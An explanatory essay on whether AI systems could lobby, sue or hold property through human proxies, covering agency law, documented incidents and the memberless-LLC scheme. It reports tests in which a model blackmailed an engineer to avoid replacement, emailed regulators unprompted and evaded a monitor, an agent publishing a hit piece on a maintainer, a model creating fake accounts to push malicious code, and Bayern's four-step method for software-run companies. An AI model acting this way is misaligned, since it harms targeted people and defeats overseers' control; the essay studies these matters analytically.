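# Whether AI Systems Could Lobby, Sue or Hold Legal Rights Through Human Proxies

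## Who can act in law, and what acting through a human proxy means

An AI system is not a legal person. It cannot hold rights or owe duties, so it cannot own property, make a contract on its own account or bring a lawsuit. But it can write a complaint, a letter to a senator or a patent application, which a person can then sign as its human proxy. A human proxy is an individual, or an organisation run by people, whose name, signature or legal status is used to carry out what an AI system has written or decided. How much an AI system could do through proxies in courts, legislatures and public registries depends largely on rules that lawyers developed earlier for companies, employees and machines.

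Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, and implies nothing about consciousness or moral worth. Every human has it, and so do companies, governments and many other bodies. The definition of "person" in the U.S. Code chapter on electronic signatures is typical. It includes individuals, corporations, trusts, estates, partnerships and joint ventures. The same chapter lists computer programs under "information", along with databases and sounds.

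Legislatures gave companies personhood because it is useful, not because a company has any more of a mind than a program has. A company can own a factory and owe a debt while its shareholders come and go, and a creditor has one defendant to sue. The arrangement also works because people fill the company's offices. The article abstracted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) traces this pattern over two thousand years, from the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body) to the Hindu idol, the waqf (an Islamic endowment) and the river. Each of these nonhuman persons had human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI system, by contrast, does the practical work itself but has no legal status, and sometimes nobody holds the responsible post.

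The law could logically recognize software as a person, but Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI systems do not currently have legal duties. Giving them such duties would require a change in the law, and some American states have passed laws to rule out that change.

### Principals, agents and instruments

Persons often act through other persons, and agency law governs how they do so. The standard American account is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars. Under its definition, which DeMott sets out in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, agency arises when one person, the principal, lets another person, the agent, know that the agent is to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees.

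Agency requires a right of control, which people tend to overlook. Paying for someone's activity, or hoping to gain from it, does not make the payer a principal. In *Batzel v. Smith*, a defamation case, a commercial sponsor had given a website operator $8,000, but the judges agreed that the operator was not the sponsor's agent because the sponsor had no right to decide what the site published.

Attribution is the rule by which an act counts as the act of a particular person or organisation. In agency law, it usually depends on authority. An agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief is based on something the principal did. DeMott gives the example of a man who used a company's e-mail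 address to buy scrap railcars and paid with a cheque for about $115,000, which bounced. The seller sued the company. The court held that an e-mail address shows some association with a firm but not authority to buy railcars for it, because otherwise a night watchman could sign contracts for the firm just as its president can.

Both the agent and the principal in an agency relationship must be persons, so a computer program can be neither. DeMott groups programs with typewriters, calculators and fax machines, as instruments of whoever uses them. The technology industry's "AI agents", which Desai (2026) describes as software that perceives, reasons and acts autonomously on a user's instructions, are therefore not agents in the legal sense. For proxies, a program's inability to be a principal matters at least as much as its inability to be an agent, which most discussions focus on. Someone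 who signs a letter at an AI system's request is not the system's agent in law, however faithfully he or she follows its instructions. The letter is the act of the signer, or of the signer's employer or client.

A program can nevertheless bind its user to a contract. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 settle this. The first is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Both acts call the program an "electronic agent" but treat it as a tool. The uniform act, in a provision the Massachusetts Legislature enacted as *Section 14*, allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The intention that contract law requires comes from the user's decision to program and deploy the machine.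 For example, if a company's computer reorders stock whenever the shelves run low, the company has placed the order.

The federal provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), requires that the program's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress also excluded briefs, pleadings and other court papers from the act's general rule, so an electronic filing has to meet the courts' own requirements. The uniform act's drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and they left judges to interpret the definition accordingly.

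Scholars dispute whether existing agency law can cover AI systems. Kolt (2026) finds it good at identifying problems, such as hidden information and doubtful loyalty, but doubts the usual remedies. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems whose decisions nobody can interpret and which act at great speed and scale. Lee goes further in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, which draws on how companies build and use these systems to argue that current agency law lacks the tools to reason about them.

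### One letter, three situations

Suppose a state environmental agency proposes stricter limits on diesel generators and receives a letter asking for a two-year delay. The letter is on a cold-storage company's letterhead and bears the signature of the company's operations manager, but an AI system wrote it. This could have happened in three quite different ways.

In **human-directed use**, a person sets the aim and uses AI as a tool to pursue it. The manager, who knows what new generators would cost and wants the delay, tells the system to draft a letter, then corrects a figure, strikes out a paragraph and sends it. The system has done clerical work, and the letter gives the manager's opinion, as the agency would assume.

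**Nominal human control** means that a person signs or approves something without serious review after an AI system has decided the substance. Here the company has told a system to watch for proposed rules and respond in the company's interest. The system finds the generator proposal, decides to ask for a delay, though it could have supported the rule and asked for a subsidy, and puts the letter in a queue with forty others. The manager clicks "approve" without reading it. The signature is valid because the manager intended to sign and had the company's authority to do so. Yet no one at the company has decided that it wants a delay. The Solicitors Journal commentary *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* proposes that the law should focus less on whether a human is nominally in the loop and more on who delegated authority to the system. By that test the company is responsible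 for the letter, which seems right, but the agency still doesn't know what the company thinks.

In **AI-initiated action**, an AI system pursues an aim that no person gave it, using a person or organisation as its front. In this version, the company uses the system only to schedule deliveries, but the system favours weak rules on generators, perhaps because the data centre it runs on depends on generators. It slips the letter in among the manager's routine compliance papers, and the manager signs it. The text may match the other two versions word for word, and the agency's file will again show a cold-storage company asking for more time.

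It is hard to tell where nominal human control ends and AI-initiated action begins, because a system with broad instructions invents intermediate goals. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper by a law professor and a legal-informatics researcher, provides some evidence. In fifty trials, an AI agent built a small web server while the test environment introduced faults: missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. The agent changed its methods, sometimes even the programming language, but never its goal. In a hundred simulated licence negotiations, agents with general instructions about matters such as cost and revenue invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

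The agents lied without anyone telling them to, but in pursuit of goals that people had set. This is evidence that agents can choose means nobody requested, but not that they pursue goals nobody requested, which a server-building task gives them little occasion to show. A system that deceives a regulator while carrying out the company's general instructions still belongs under nominal human control, even if the lie is unwelcome. AI-initiated action is the narrower case in which no person set the goal.

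### Influence that extends no one's intentions

The concern about lobbying in particular goes back to January 2023, when Nay suggested in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists* that lobbying "may be the first crack in AI influence on public policy". Three weeks later, Nay (2023) expanded the argument in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* and tested a language model on a lobbyist's tasks.

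Nay's argument starts from an ordinary business incentive. Firms first use AI to help human lobbyists with small parts of the job. Oversight costs money and slows a campaign down, so each year firms supervise the system a little less, both when it judges which policies matter and when it writes letters to officials. At some point the influence is no longer a direct extension of what any human intended. Nay treats an AI system that lobbies for its own ends as the obvious danger, but the essay focuses on this less obvious one, which explicitly doesn't require a system with strong goals of its own. Many systems, without coordinating, could nudge debate toward policies that human lobbyists would not have pursued, either through formal letters or by shaping legislators' impressions of public opinion. In the terms used above, this is nominal human control on a large scale.

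The second half of Nay's argument is that law is the only democratically made record of what a society values, and therefore the best source from which AI systems could learn how to behave. If AI systems help to write that record, they will be learning partly from themselves. Nay concludes that AI should stop short of making law, but does not settle where helping to write law becomes making it, or how disclosure rules should change.

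The weakest part of Nay's argument is the premise that legislation largely reflects citizens' beliefs. Human lobbying already distorts legislation, and Nay measures drift against what human lobbyists would have sought, which is not the same as what citizens want. Nay also grants that cheap AI lobbying could help nonprofits and individuals who cannot afford human lobbyists, and that campaign donations probably matter more than any letter. These points leave a narrower but fairly solid claim, that officials read letters as evidence that somebody wants something, and that this evidence gets worse as fewer people decide what the letters ask for.

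*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from those who petition the state to the state itself. It argues that institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and because institutions cannot run without human labour. This dependence on labour puts implicit pressure on the state, since officials use discretion, soldiers can refuse orders, and a government funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep workers productive. On this account, replacing the humans with AI would remove that pressure, even if no AI system had sought power.

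The argument as applied to law is that AI may come to draft statutes, interpret them and even decide cases. Human discretion would shrink, and law could become too complex for people to deal with directly. Politicians would still vote, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues give the legal system only a few paragraphs and call this future conceivable, so it is best treated as a mechanism to watch for. Competition between states drives much of this mechanism, and courts and legislatures face less competitive pressure than armies do.

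### Status, attribution and governance

Some scholars have proposed legal personhood for AI systems because these systems can do things that nobody intended, which might seem to leave nobody responsible. Gervais and Nay think this proposal confuses three separate questions. *Status* concerns who is a legal person, with rights and standing to sue. *Attribution* concerns whom a court should treat as having acted, and whose intention it should treat as behind the act. *Governance* covers how liability, regulation and insurance work in practice.

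They argue that attribution works without legal status and that courts have long practised it. Judges convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew and meant. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller insisted he had been joking, because his words and conduct looked serious to the buyer. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's commentary on the paper, cites a more recent case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

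Gervais and Nay argue, for three reasons, that a court can find intention in an AI system's conduct without making it a person in all but name. First, courts attribute intention one doctrine at a time, so conduct that counts as intentional in a negligence suit need not count as intentional in a criminal trial, whereas personhood brings all its consequences at once. Second, responsibility stays with a human or a company: "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." Third, the system gains no rights. The third reason matters most for lobbying and litigation, and it seems correct, since a tribunal that holds an airline to its chatbot's promise does not give the chatbot a right to sue.

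Critics of AI personhood call it "a blunt instrument" because a court cannot usefully fine or shame a program, and the people who built it could hide behind it. On the other side, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that someone must establish which AI agent acted before anyone can decide who is liable, and that a new kind of legal entity would help. This is a real gap in the approach of attributing an AI agent's actions to a person, which assumes that those actions can be traced to someone. Gervais and Nay observe that in several American states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

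When an AI system pursues an aim nobody gave it, the deployer is more firmly liable under DeMott's older and cruder theory than under Gervais and Nay's, even though this is the case in which the human had least to do with the decision. Gervais and Nay compare the deployer to an employer, who is liable for what employees do within the scope of their work but can argue that an employee was on a "frolic", a private errand outside the job. An AI system pursuing an aim nobody gave it looks very like an employee on a frolic. This defence isn't available on DeMott's view, which treats the system as an instrument, like a typewriter, so a malfunction leaves the user in the same position as any other faulty instrument would. Gervais and Nay would limit the defence by reading broad instructions as a broad scope of employment, but the delivery-scheduling system in the example had narrow instructions.

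Either way, attribution is meant to settle who is responsible for a harm or a promise. In all three situations, the manager's signature attributes the generator letter to the cold-storage company, so the agency knows whom to pursue if the letter contains a false figure. But the agency cannot tell from the signature whether anyone at the company wanted the delay.

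## How an AI system could come to have a human act for it

Software can write a letter like the one about diesel generators, but it can't supply the required signature. So an AI system needs a person to act for it before any court, agency or registry. This could come about in four ways. A user could stop reviewing what the system does, a stranger could accept payment to act for it, a user could grow attached to a chatbot and take up its cause, or a candidate for office could promise in advance to do what a system decides. Each has at least one real precedent, but the precedents are mostly outside the law and weaker than the headlines about them suggest.

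### Delegation

Delegation is probably the most common of these. Someone sets up a system, checks its work for a while, finds it good enough and stops checking. In the best-documented case, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

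The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's explanation. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about its work. When the agent reported that a maintainer had commented, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. After complaints arrived, the operator's only guidance was "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared.

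Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent wrote and published the post without direction at 75%. He gives 20% to the operator having ordered or approved it, and 5% to a human having posed as an AI. The main forensic evidence, from an earlier post on The Shamblog, is that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. But the operator is anonymous and has released no logs. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers only to an "alleged AI agent", and notes that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was by humans posing as AI. That caution seems right for any story of this kind, though the operator's account is at least unflattering.

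If the version of events Shambaugh considers most likely is correct, human control was nominal. The operator chose the aim, getting fixes into scientific software, and left everything else to the agent, which attacked a person who stood in the way. The classification is less clear-cut because the agent ran on OpenClaw, software that keeps an agent's personality in a plain-English "soul" file that the agent is allowed to edit. This agent's file included the line "Don't stand down", and the operator doesn't know when that line appeared. A system that can rewrite its own instructions can drift from its user's aim without anyone noticing, and the user would still be the only person involved.

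An operator who told an AI system "you respond, dont ask me" about proposed regulations would be in much the same position as the cold-storage manager with forty unread letters. But while MJ Rathbun could publish through its own accounts without using anyone's name, a court filing would need the operator's name, which gives the operator at least one reason to read it.

### Payment

If an AI system's own user won't sign for it, the system could pay someone else to. RentAHuman is an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people. Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it on February 1, 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Liteplo had built it in a day and a half with AI-written code. People list their skills and hourly rates, and agents pay them in cryptocurrency to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. By July the platform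 claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The company's profile at Y Combinator, the start-up investor backing it, also mentions data collection for robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat.

The number of sign-ups is a poor measure of how much hiring takes place. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. The fullest evidence is in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), for which Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 job offers publicly visible on February 20. Many offers sought several workers, and some sought hundreds. The offers had 12,049 places in total, and requesters had filled under 1% of them. The median pay was $25 per worker. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a job and sent proof, but never received an acceptance or any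 money. This evidence covers the marketplace's first three weeks, and the marketplace may work better now.

It is also hard to say how many of the employers were AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 offers, about a third, came through software connections rather than the website. A person can use such a connection and a program can operate a web browser, so the number of offers written by AI systems could be lower or higher than 99. Timing provides a little more evidence, since one account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds. Workers have much less evidence than the researchers did, because the platform's records labelled the poster "human" in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 that came through software.

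Even when an AI agent does the hiring, a person or company is usually behind it. JURIST's commentator describes the typical agent on the platform as working for a company or a developer, which makes the arrangement human-directed use or nominal human control, depending on how closely the company or developer is watching. Two accounts come closer to AI-initiated action. One, named "Cursor Agent" and apparently a coding assistant inside a programmer's editor, advertised seven software and design jobs, possibly without the programmer's knowledge, though the jobs would still have served the programmer's project. The other offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body." This seems to be the AI acting on its own initiative, but it is also just what a person would write, or prompt a model to write, for fun.

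Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive offers into six kinds, none of which involves a court paper or a petition to government. The most relevant are four offers for people to assume someone else's professional identity. One paid $60 an hour for a worker to appear as another person in job interviews and daily team meetings. Seven other offers, apparently from one automated system, were for telephoning a public library and reporting the answers in a fixed format. A buyer who can hire people to do these things could presumably hire someone to sign a letter to a senator. Software can now place such orders, but the abuse did not begin with AI. Earlier research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, involved abuse.

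Legally, a worker who signs something for an AI agent is acting either for the person behind the account or only for themselves. Workers on RentAHuman cannot reliably find out which.

### Persuasion and attachment

A user who believes that a chatbot is conscious may campaign for it unpaid, and may set up an organisation to do so. The clearest example is the United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR), which Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded in December 2024. *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the idea came out of Samadi's conversations with ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which he called Maya and "darling". Futurism's *Everybody Hurts* reports that the group claims three humans and seven AIs as members, and that it told *The Guardian* it was formed at the AIs' request. Stanford CodeX's directory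 entry, *United Foundation for AI Rights*, lists it as a Houston nonprofit that develops policy on AI personhood.

By its own account, UFAIR is a human organisation that promotes legal recognition for AI systems because AI systems asked it to. If that account is accurate, its work is AI-initiated action, and no other case on public record fits the definition as closely.

The description is doubtful given who appears to make the decisions there. UFAIR's (2025) press release for what it called a Public Rights Notice credits Maya as a cofounder and quotes Samadi. Maya also wrote some of the group's blog posts, wholly or in part. But a chatbot of this kind answers when a user writes to it. Somebody has to open the conversation, choose the question and decide what to do with the reply, and at UFAIR that appears to be Samadi. In law, the nonprofit's decisions belong to the people who run it. OpenAI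 also has some control over the AI members. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, it temporarily removed the option to choose GPT-4o, the model that all seven ran on.

That settles who can decide, but not where the idea came from. Maya may have proposed a rights group. Outsiders would need the full transcripts to know, and even those might not help much, because chatbots tend to go along with the people they talk to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in May 2025 that a test version of Claude Opus 4 was somewhat more likely than its predecessor to "enthusiastically reinforce the user's values". If GPT-4o, another company's model, behaves similarly, a user who half suspects that it is conscious will find it agreeing, then elaborating, then suggesting what the two of them might do about it. Such conversations can lead to a rights group or a lawsuit even if the chatbot has no aim of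 its own.

So UFAIR looks most like human-directed use, though the people involved sincerely believe it is something else. The users who rallied to bring back GPT-4o are an easier case, because they wanted a product returned and complained to the company that had withdrawn it.

### Declared deference

In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, a city of about 65,000 people, and pledged to govern it through a chatbot called VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) reports that Miller built the chatbot himself, modelled it on OpenAI's GPT-4 and offered to serve as its "meat avatar".

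News reports differ on who would have signed official papers. In NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election*, the bot, VIC, was to sign or veto legislation while Miller attended ceremonies. StateScoop reports that Miller would have signed the papers to make VIC's policies official. Only the second arrangement could have worked, because the county had already decided that Miller was the candidate. Laramie County's official statement, *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, declared that no AI candidate was running. Wyoming law requires a candidate to be a qualified elector, and Miller had applied in person as a registered voter. The law may allow a ballot to list a candidate by the name he is generally known by, but Miller was not generally known as VIC.

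Miller received 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%. By then OpenAI had shut down his account, according to Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball*. He conceded and announced a new organisation, the Rational Governance Alliance.

The campaign itself was human-directed use, since Miller had the idea, built the bot and filed the papers. If he had won and kept his word, the mayor's decisions would have been under nominal human control, because their substance would have come from VIC. But keeping his word would have been up to him, since he would have held the office and could have reworded the chatbot's instructions or ignored an answer he disliked.

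Unlike the operator of MJ Rathbun or an anonymous employer on RentAHuman, Miller told everyone what he was doing. Voters knew what they were being offered, and about 97% of them rejected it. If an official followed a chatbot's advice on every bill without saying so, the public record would look the same as if he had made up his own mind.

### Contact and pressure that nobody requested

A system might also approach people who have no connection with it. MJ Rathbun did this, if it was acting autonomously, when it published a post to shame a stranger into accepting its code. Most of the other evidence comes from tests, whose conditions matter a good deal.

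Anthropic described one simulation when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model worked as an information-management assistant at a fictional pharmaceutical company, where it found plans to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial from regulators. A simulated user asked it a simple and only loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, the model e-mailed the Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, with copies to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica. It signed the e-mail "AI Assistant" rather than using a person's name.

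The model had instructions to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedure. Anthropic says that such whistleblowing has appeared only in tests that combined wide access to tools with special instructions to take initiative, although its testers saw milder versions under subtler prompts. The testers also ran a classifier over 414 test conversations per model to count surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4, compared with 45, 42 and 36 for three other Claude models. These counts include many actions other than e-mailing regulators, and they come from scenarios that Anthropic built to provoke trouble, so they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often such actions happen in ordinary use.

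Nobody asked the model to report to the authorities, but somebody did tell it to act on its values, so the action was at most partly AI-initiated. In any case, the report was a request for regulators to enforce existing law.

A second group of Anthropic's tests gave the model a reason to act on its own behalf. Acting as an assistant at another fictional company, it read e-mails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the e-mails stated that the new system shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such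 as e-mailing pleas to key decision-makers, but Anthropic did not publish how often it chose them.

The pleas are more relevant to lobbying than the blackmail, which got the publicity. A system that writes to the people with power over its future and asks them to decide differently is petitioning. Nobody had given the model the goal of surviving, although an instruction did turn its attention to its goals. This is as close as the published tests come to AI-initiated action, but the model was appealing to a fictional employer.

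In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model created fake accounts to push a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The model had internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off. AISI (2026) says the episode caused no real-world harm. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI attributes this behaviour to the agents' persistence at the task it had set.

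### Ability, inclination and the law

An AI system can already do most of what is needed to recruit a proxy. It can write to strangers, post a job and argue its case at length. AI systems were weak at secrecy in 2025. When Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a second model that was monitoring it, it never succeeded if the monitor could read its reasoning, and succeeded 19% of the time if its reasoning was hidden. Models have improved so much since then that these numbers are out of date. Recruitment may not require much secrecy anyway, because RentAHuman's workers don't know who is hiring them and a busy manager doesn't read what he approves.

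The evidence that AI systems are inclined to act through humans is much weaker. In the same 2025 assessment, Anthropic looked for hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 through interviews, staged temptations and reviews of real use, and found no coherent ones. When Anthropic tried to elicit goals directly, for example by writing the start of the model's reasoning, the model sometimes said it wanted to convince humans that it was conscious and to protect the rights of sentient AIs. These are the only political goals in this evidence that a model expressed as its own, and the model took no steps to act on them.

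No documented case here shows an AI system seeking a change in the law for an aim of its own. UFAIR does want the law to change, but people run it. The systems that acted without a request did so to get a code change accepted, a fraud investigated or a replacement called off. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because none of these tests presented a pending bill about AI to a model that had an e-mail account and a user who routinely approved whatever it drafted.

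## Companies, trusts and nominees that could hold property for an AI system

An AI system that pays people to act for it needs money, but it cannot legally own any. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, find that the law classes AI systems as objects, not holders of rights, wherever it has ruled on the matter. An agent on RentAHuman can still pay a worker, because any program with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the coins in it. Those coins belong to whoever runs the agent, but if nobody can find that person, someone else may acquire the coins. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, points out that property law already reassigns abandoned property that cannot be traced to an owner, though AI systems that copy and govern themselves would complicate the rules.

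A company can own property because it is a legal person. An AI system that controlled a company could use everything the company owned, and companies need less human involvement than most people think.

### Bayern's memberless company

A limited liability company (LLC) is an American business form whose owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts. The members write most of its rules themselves, in a contract called an operating agreement, and it needs no board of directors. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, saw this freedom as a way to give software most of the benefits of legal personhood.

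Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, imagines software that runs a network of vending machines. It takes payment in bitcoin, hires people to restock the machines, checks that they have done so and pays them, all without a bank account. An LLC would let it do the rest of what a business does, such as owning premises or suing a supplier. Bayern set out the method in a 2015 paper, reprinted as Bayern (2016), and it has four steps:

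1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the machines that the software runs on and any rights in the software.
4. The founder withdraws.

The company that remains has no members, and its operating agreement gives legal force to the software's decisions. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, notes that the software could be as simple as a few "if" statements or a random decision generator. The company would need some way to respond to a lawsuit, since a defendant that ignores one loses by default. The founder could arrange this in advance by retaining a lawyer with power only to defend the company.

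The fourth step is the disputed one. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act is a model statute that underlies the law of more than twenty states, according to Bayern (2019). Under it, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. If the founder of a file-storage company withdraws on 1 March and the operating agreement doesn't address this, the company dissolves at the end of May. It must then settle its affairs, which can take years, and it can still sue and be sued in the meantime.

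The 90-day rule allows for ordinary gaps in membership. In one of Bayern's examples, the last surviving parent in a family company dies and the children have thirty days to become members. Bayern proposes contracting out of the rule. The act's list of provisions that an operating agreement cannot change includes a member's right to ask a court for dissolution because of fraud or oppression, but not the 90-day rule, so it seems that an agreement can replace the 90 days with an unlimited period. New York's statute allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* repeats Bayern's example of a million years.

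If a state required an LLC to have a member, the founder could use another LLC as the member. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, with the same operating agreement, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each then has one member, so the 90-day period never starts. Corporate law has long restricted circular ownership by barring a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, because managers could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes generally contain no such restriction.

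*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) also describes a company whose members have no practical power. The founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to join, requires 990 of them to agree to any change, and pays 20 of them to vote no every time. A simpler version needs four people who like the project and sign a contract not to interfere with the software.

### Whether the statutes allow it

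Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that LLC statutes do not allow a company with no members. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and on Scherer's reading a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Scherer also relies on provisions that put members or managers in charge, and on a New York section that uses "him or her" for a manager, which suggests that the legislature had humans in mind. More broadly, Scherer argues that a court would find a company run by nobody absurd and would refuse to read the statute as allowing one.

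Bayern has good answers based on the statutory text. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute allows some companies without members to continue. Companies routinely manage other companies, regardless of the pronoun the drafters used. Virginia allows an LLC to be formed without members and sets no default time limit. Bayern's strongest support is the official comment on the 2013 version of the uniform act, which describes the act's dissolution rules as defaults, except for dissolution by a court or the state.

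So Bayern is probably right that an operating agreement can override the 90-day rule. It is less clear whether a company can then continue indefinitely without members. Legislatures allowed memberless companies to cover gaps between members and to permit "shelf companies", which someone registers in advance and keeps until a buyer wants one. In both cases, the company is expected to gain a member. Bayern concedes that a shelf company differs from one that runs itself, and a judge who disliked self-running companies could give that difference considerable weight.

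The paired companies have a stronger legal basis than a memberless company. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, calls Bayern's claim about memberless companies "questionable" but accepts that the pair would work. Each company has a member that is a legal person, so the pair satisfies both New York's definition and the dissolution rule. A court could still stop the arrangement, but only by looking past its form to its purpose, which American courts are reluctant to do with business structures that a statute permits.

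Bayern also argues that a challenge would come too late to be useful. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn who owns it and sue. Nobody has wronged them, and it is hard to say what a court should do with the house. The argument is convincing for neighbours but less so for an unpaid builder or a state attorney general. Bayern accepts that the state could sue such a company or dissolve it.

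No court appears to have recognised a company with no human behind it. The nearest thing to official acceptance comes from an experiment by LoPucki, a law professor, with a corporation rather than an LLC. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be humans, but it lets the corporation's founding document provide for management by something other than a board. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* takes the usual view that a corporation's managers must be humans too. LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, which had no board and was managed by another company, BA 230 LLC. Delaware granted the charter, later accepted an annual report that named no director, and still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017. But a registry clerk's acceptance of a form is weak evidence of how a judge would rule, and this corporation had a human, LoPucki, behind it.

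### Why one permissive state is enough

Bayern has said legislatures could easily amend their statutes if they disliked memberless companies. LoPucki thinks they could not do so effectively, because governments compete to sell company registrations. A founder can register a company anywhere and operate it almost anywhere else, and the law of the state where it is registered continues to govern its internal affairs. If New York banned software-controlled companies, a founder could register in another state and still do business in New York.

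Company registrations supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A state that tightens its rules loses this business to states that don't, so LoPucki expects the competition to leave hardly any regulation. Software could exploit this competition by registering copies of its company in several places, some of which charge as little as seventy dollars. LoPucki calculates that if ten governments were each 90% likely to ban such companies, a company with a copy in each could expect one copy to survive.

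A person has to found the first company, but that company can found others and put software in charge of them. An AI system would therefore need a willing human proxy only once. LoPucki assumes that founders set the software's objectives before they leave, and lists motives including philanthropy, curiosity, escaping liability and terrorism. A company pursuing its absent founder's aims is closer to a will or an endowment than to AI-initiated action, though nobody would be left to notice if the company's aims drifted.

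LoPucki and Bayern disagree about what such a company would gain. Bayern claims only the basic capacities, such as owning, contracting and suing, and treats constitutional rights as a separate question. LoPucki expects the company would also have rights to speak and to spend money on politics. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that corporations may spend money to influence elections. On LoPucki's account, wealthy software-run companies could therefore pay anonymously to defeat a law against them. This goes further than the case does, because the Court defended corporate speech partly on the ground that corporations are associations of citizens, and a company with no members is not such an association.

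LoPucki's argument that a single state's ban would achieve little is persuasive, but the claim that states won't try is less convincing. Several states have passed laws against AI personhood, and a proposed Ohio law would bar AI systems from owning property. However, AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* notes that the laws excluding AI from personhood leave questions about corporations open. A statute declaring that no AI system is a person does not obviously affect an LLC, which is already a legal person.

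Federal rules may matter more, because a founder can't avoid them by choosing another state. The Internal Revenue Service requires a company that wants a tax number to name an individual as its responsible party. An American bank must identify an individual who controls the company before opening an account. The founder can fill both roles at the start, but both records become false when the founder leaves. Bayern's software avoids the bank by using bitcoin, but it can then deal only with people who accept bitcoin.

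### Easier routes that keep a human

A founder who wants an AI system to run a business doesn't need to go to this trouble. They can stay on as the only member of an ordinary LLC and do what the software recommends. Bayern considers this arrangement fragile, because the founder could rewrite the operating agreement at any time and keep the money. The founder's power to do so is an advantage for the people involved. The arrangement is the simplest form of nominal human control, and it is legal everywhere.

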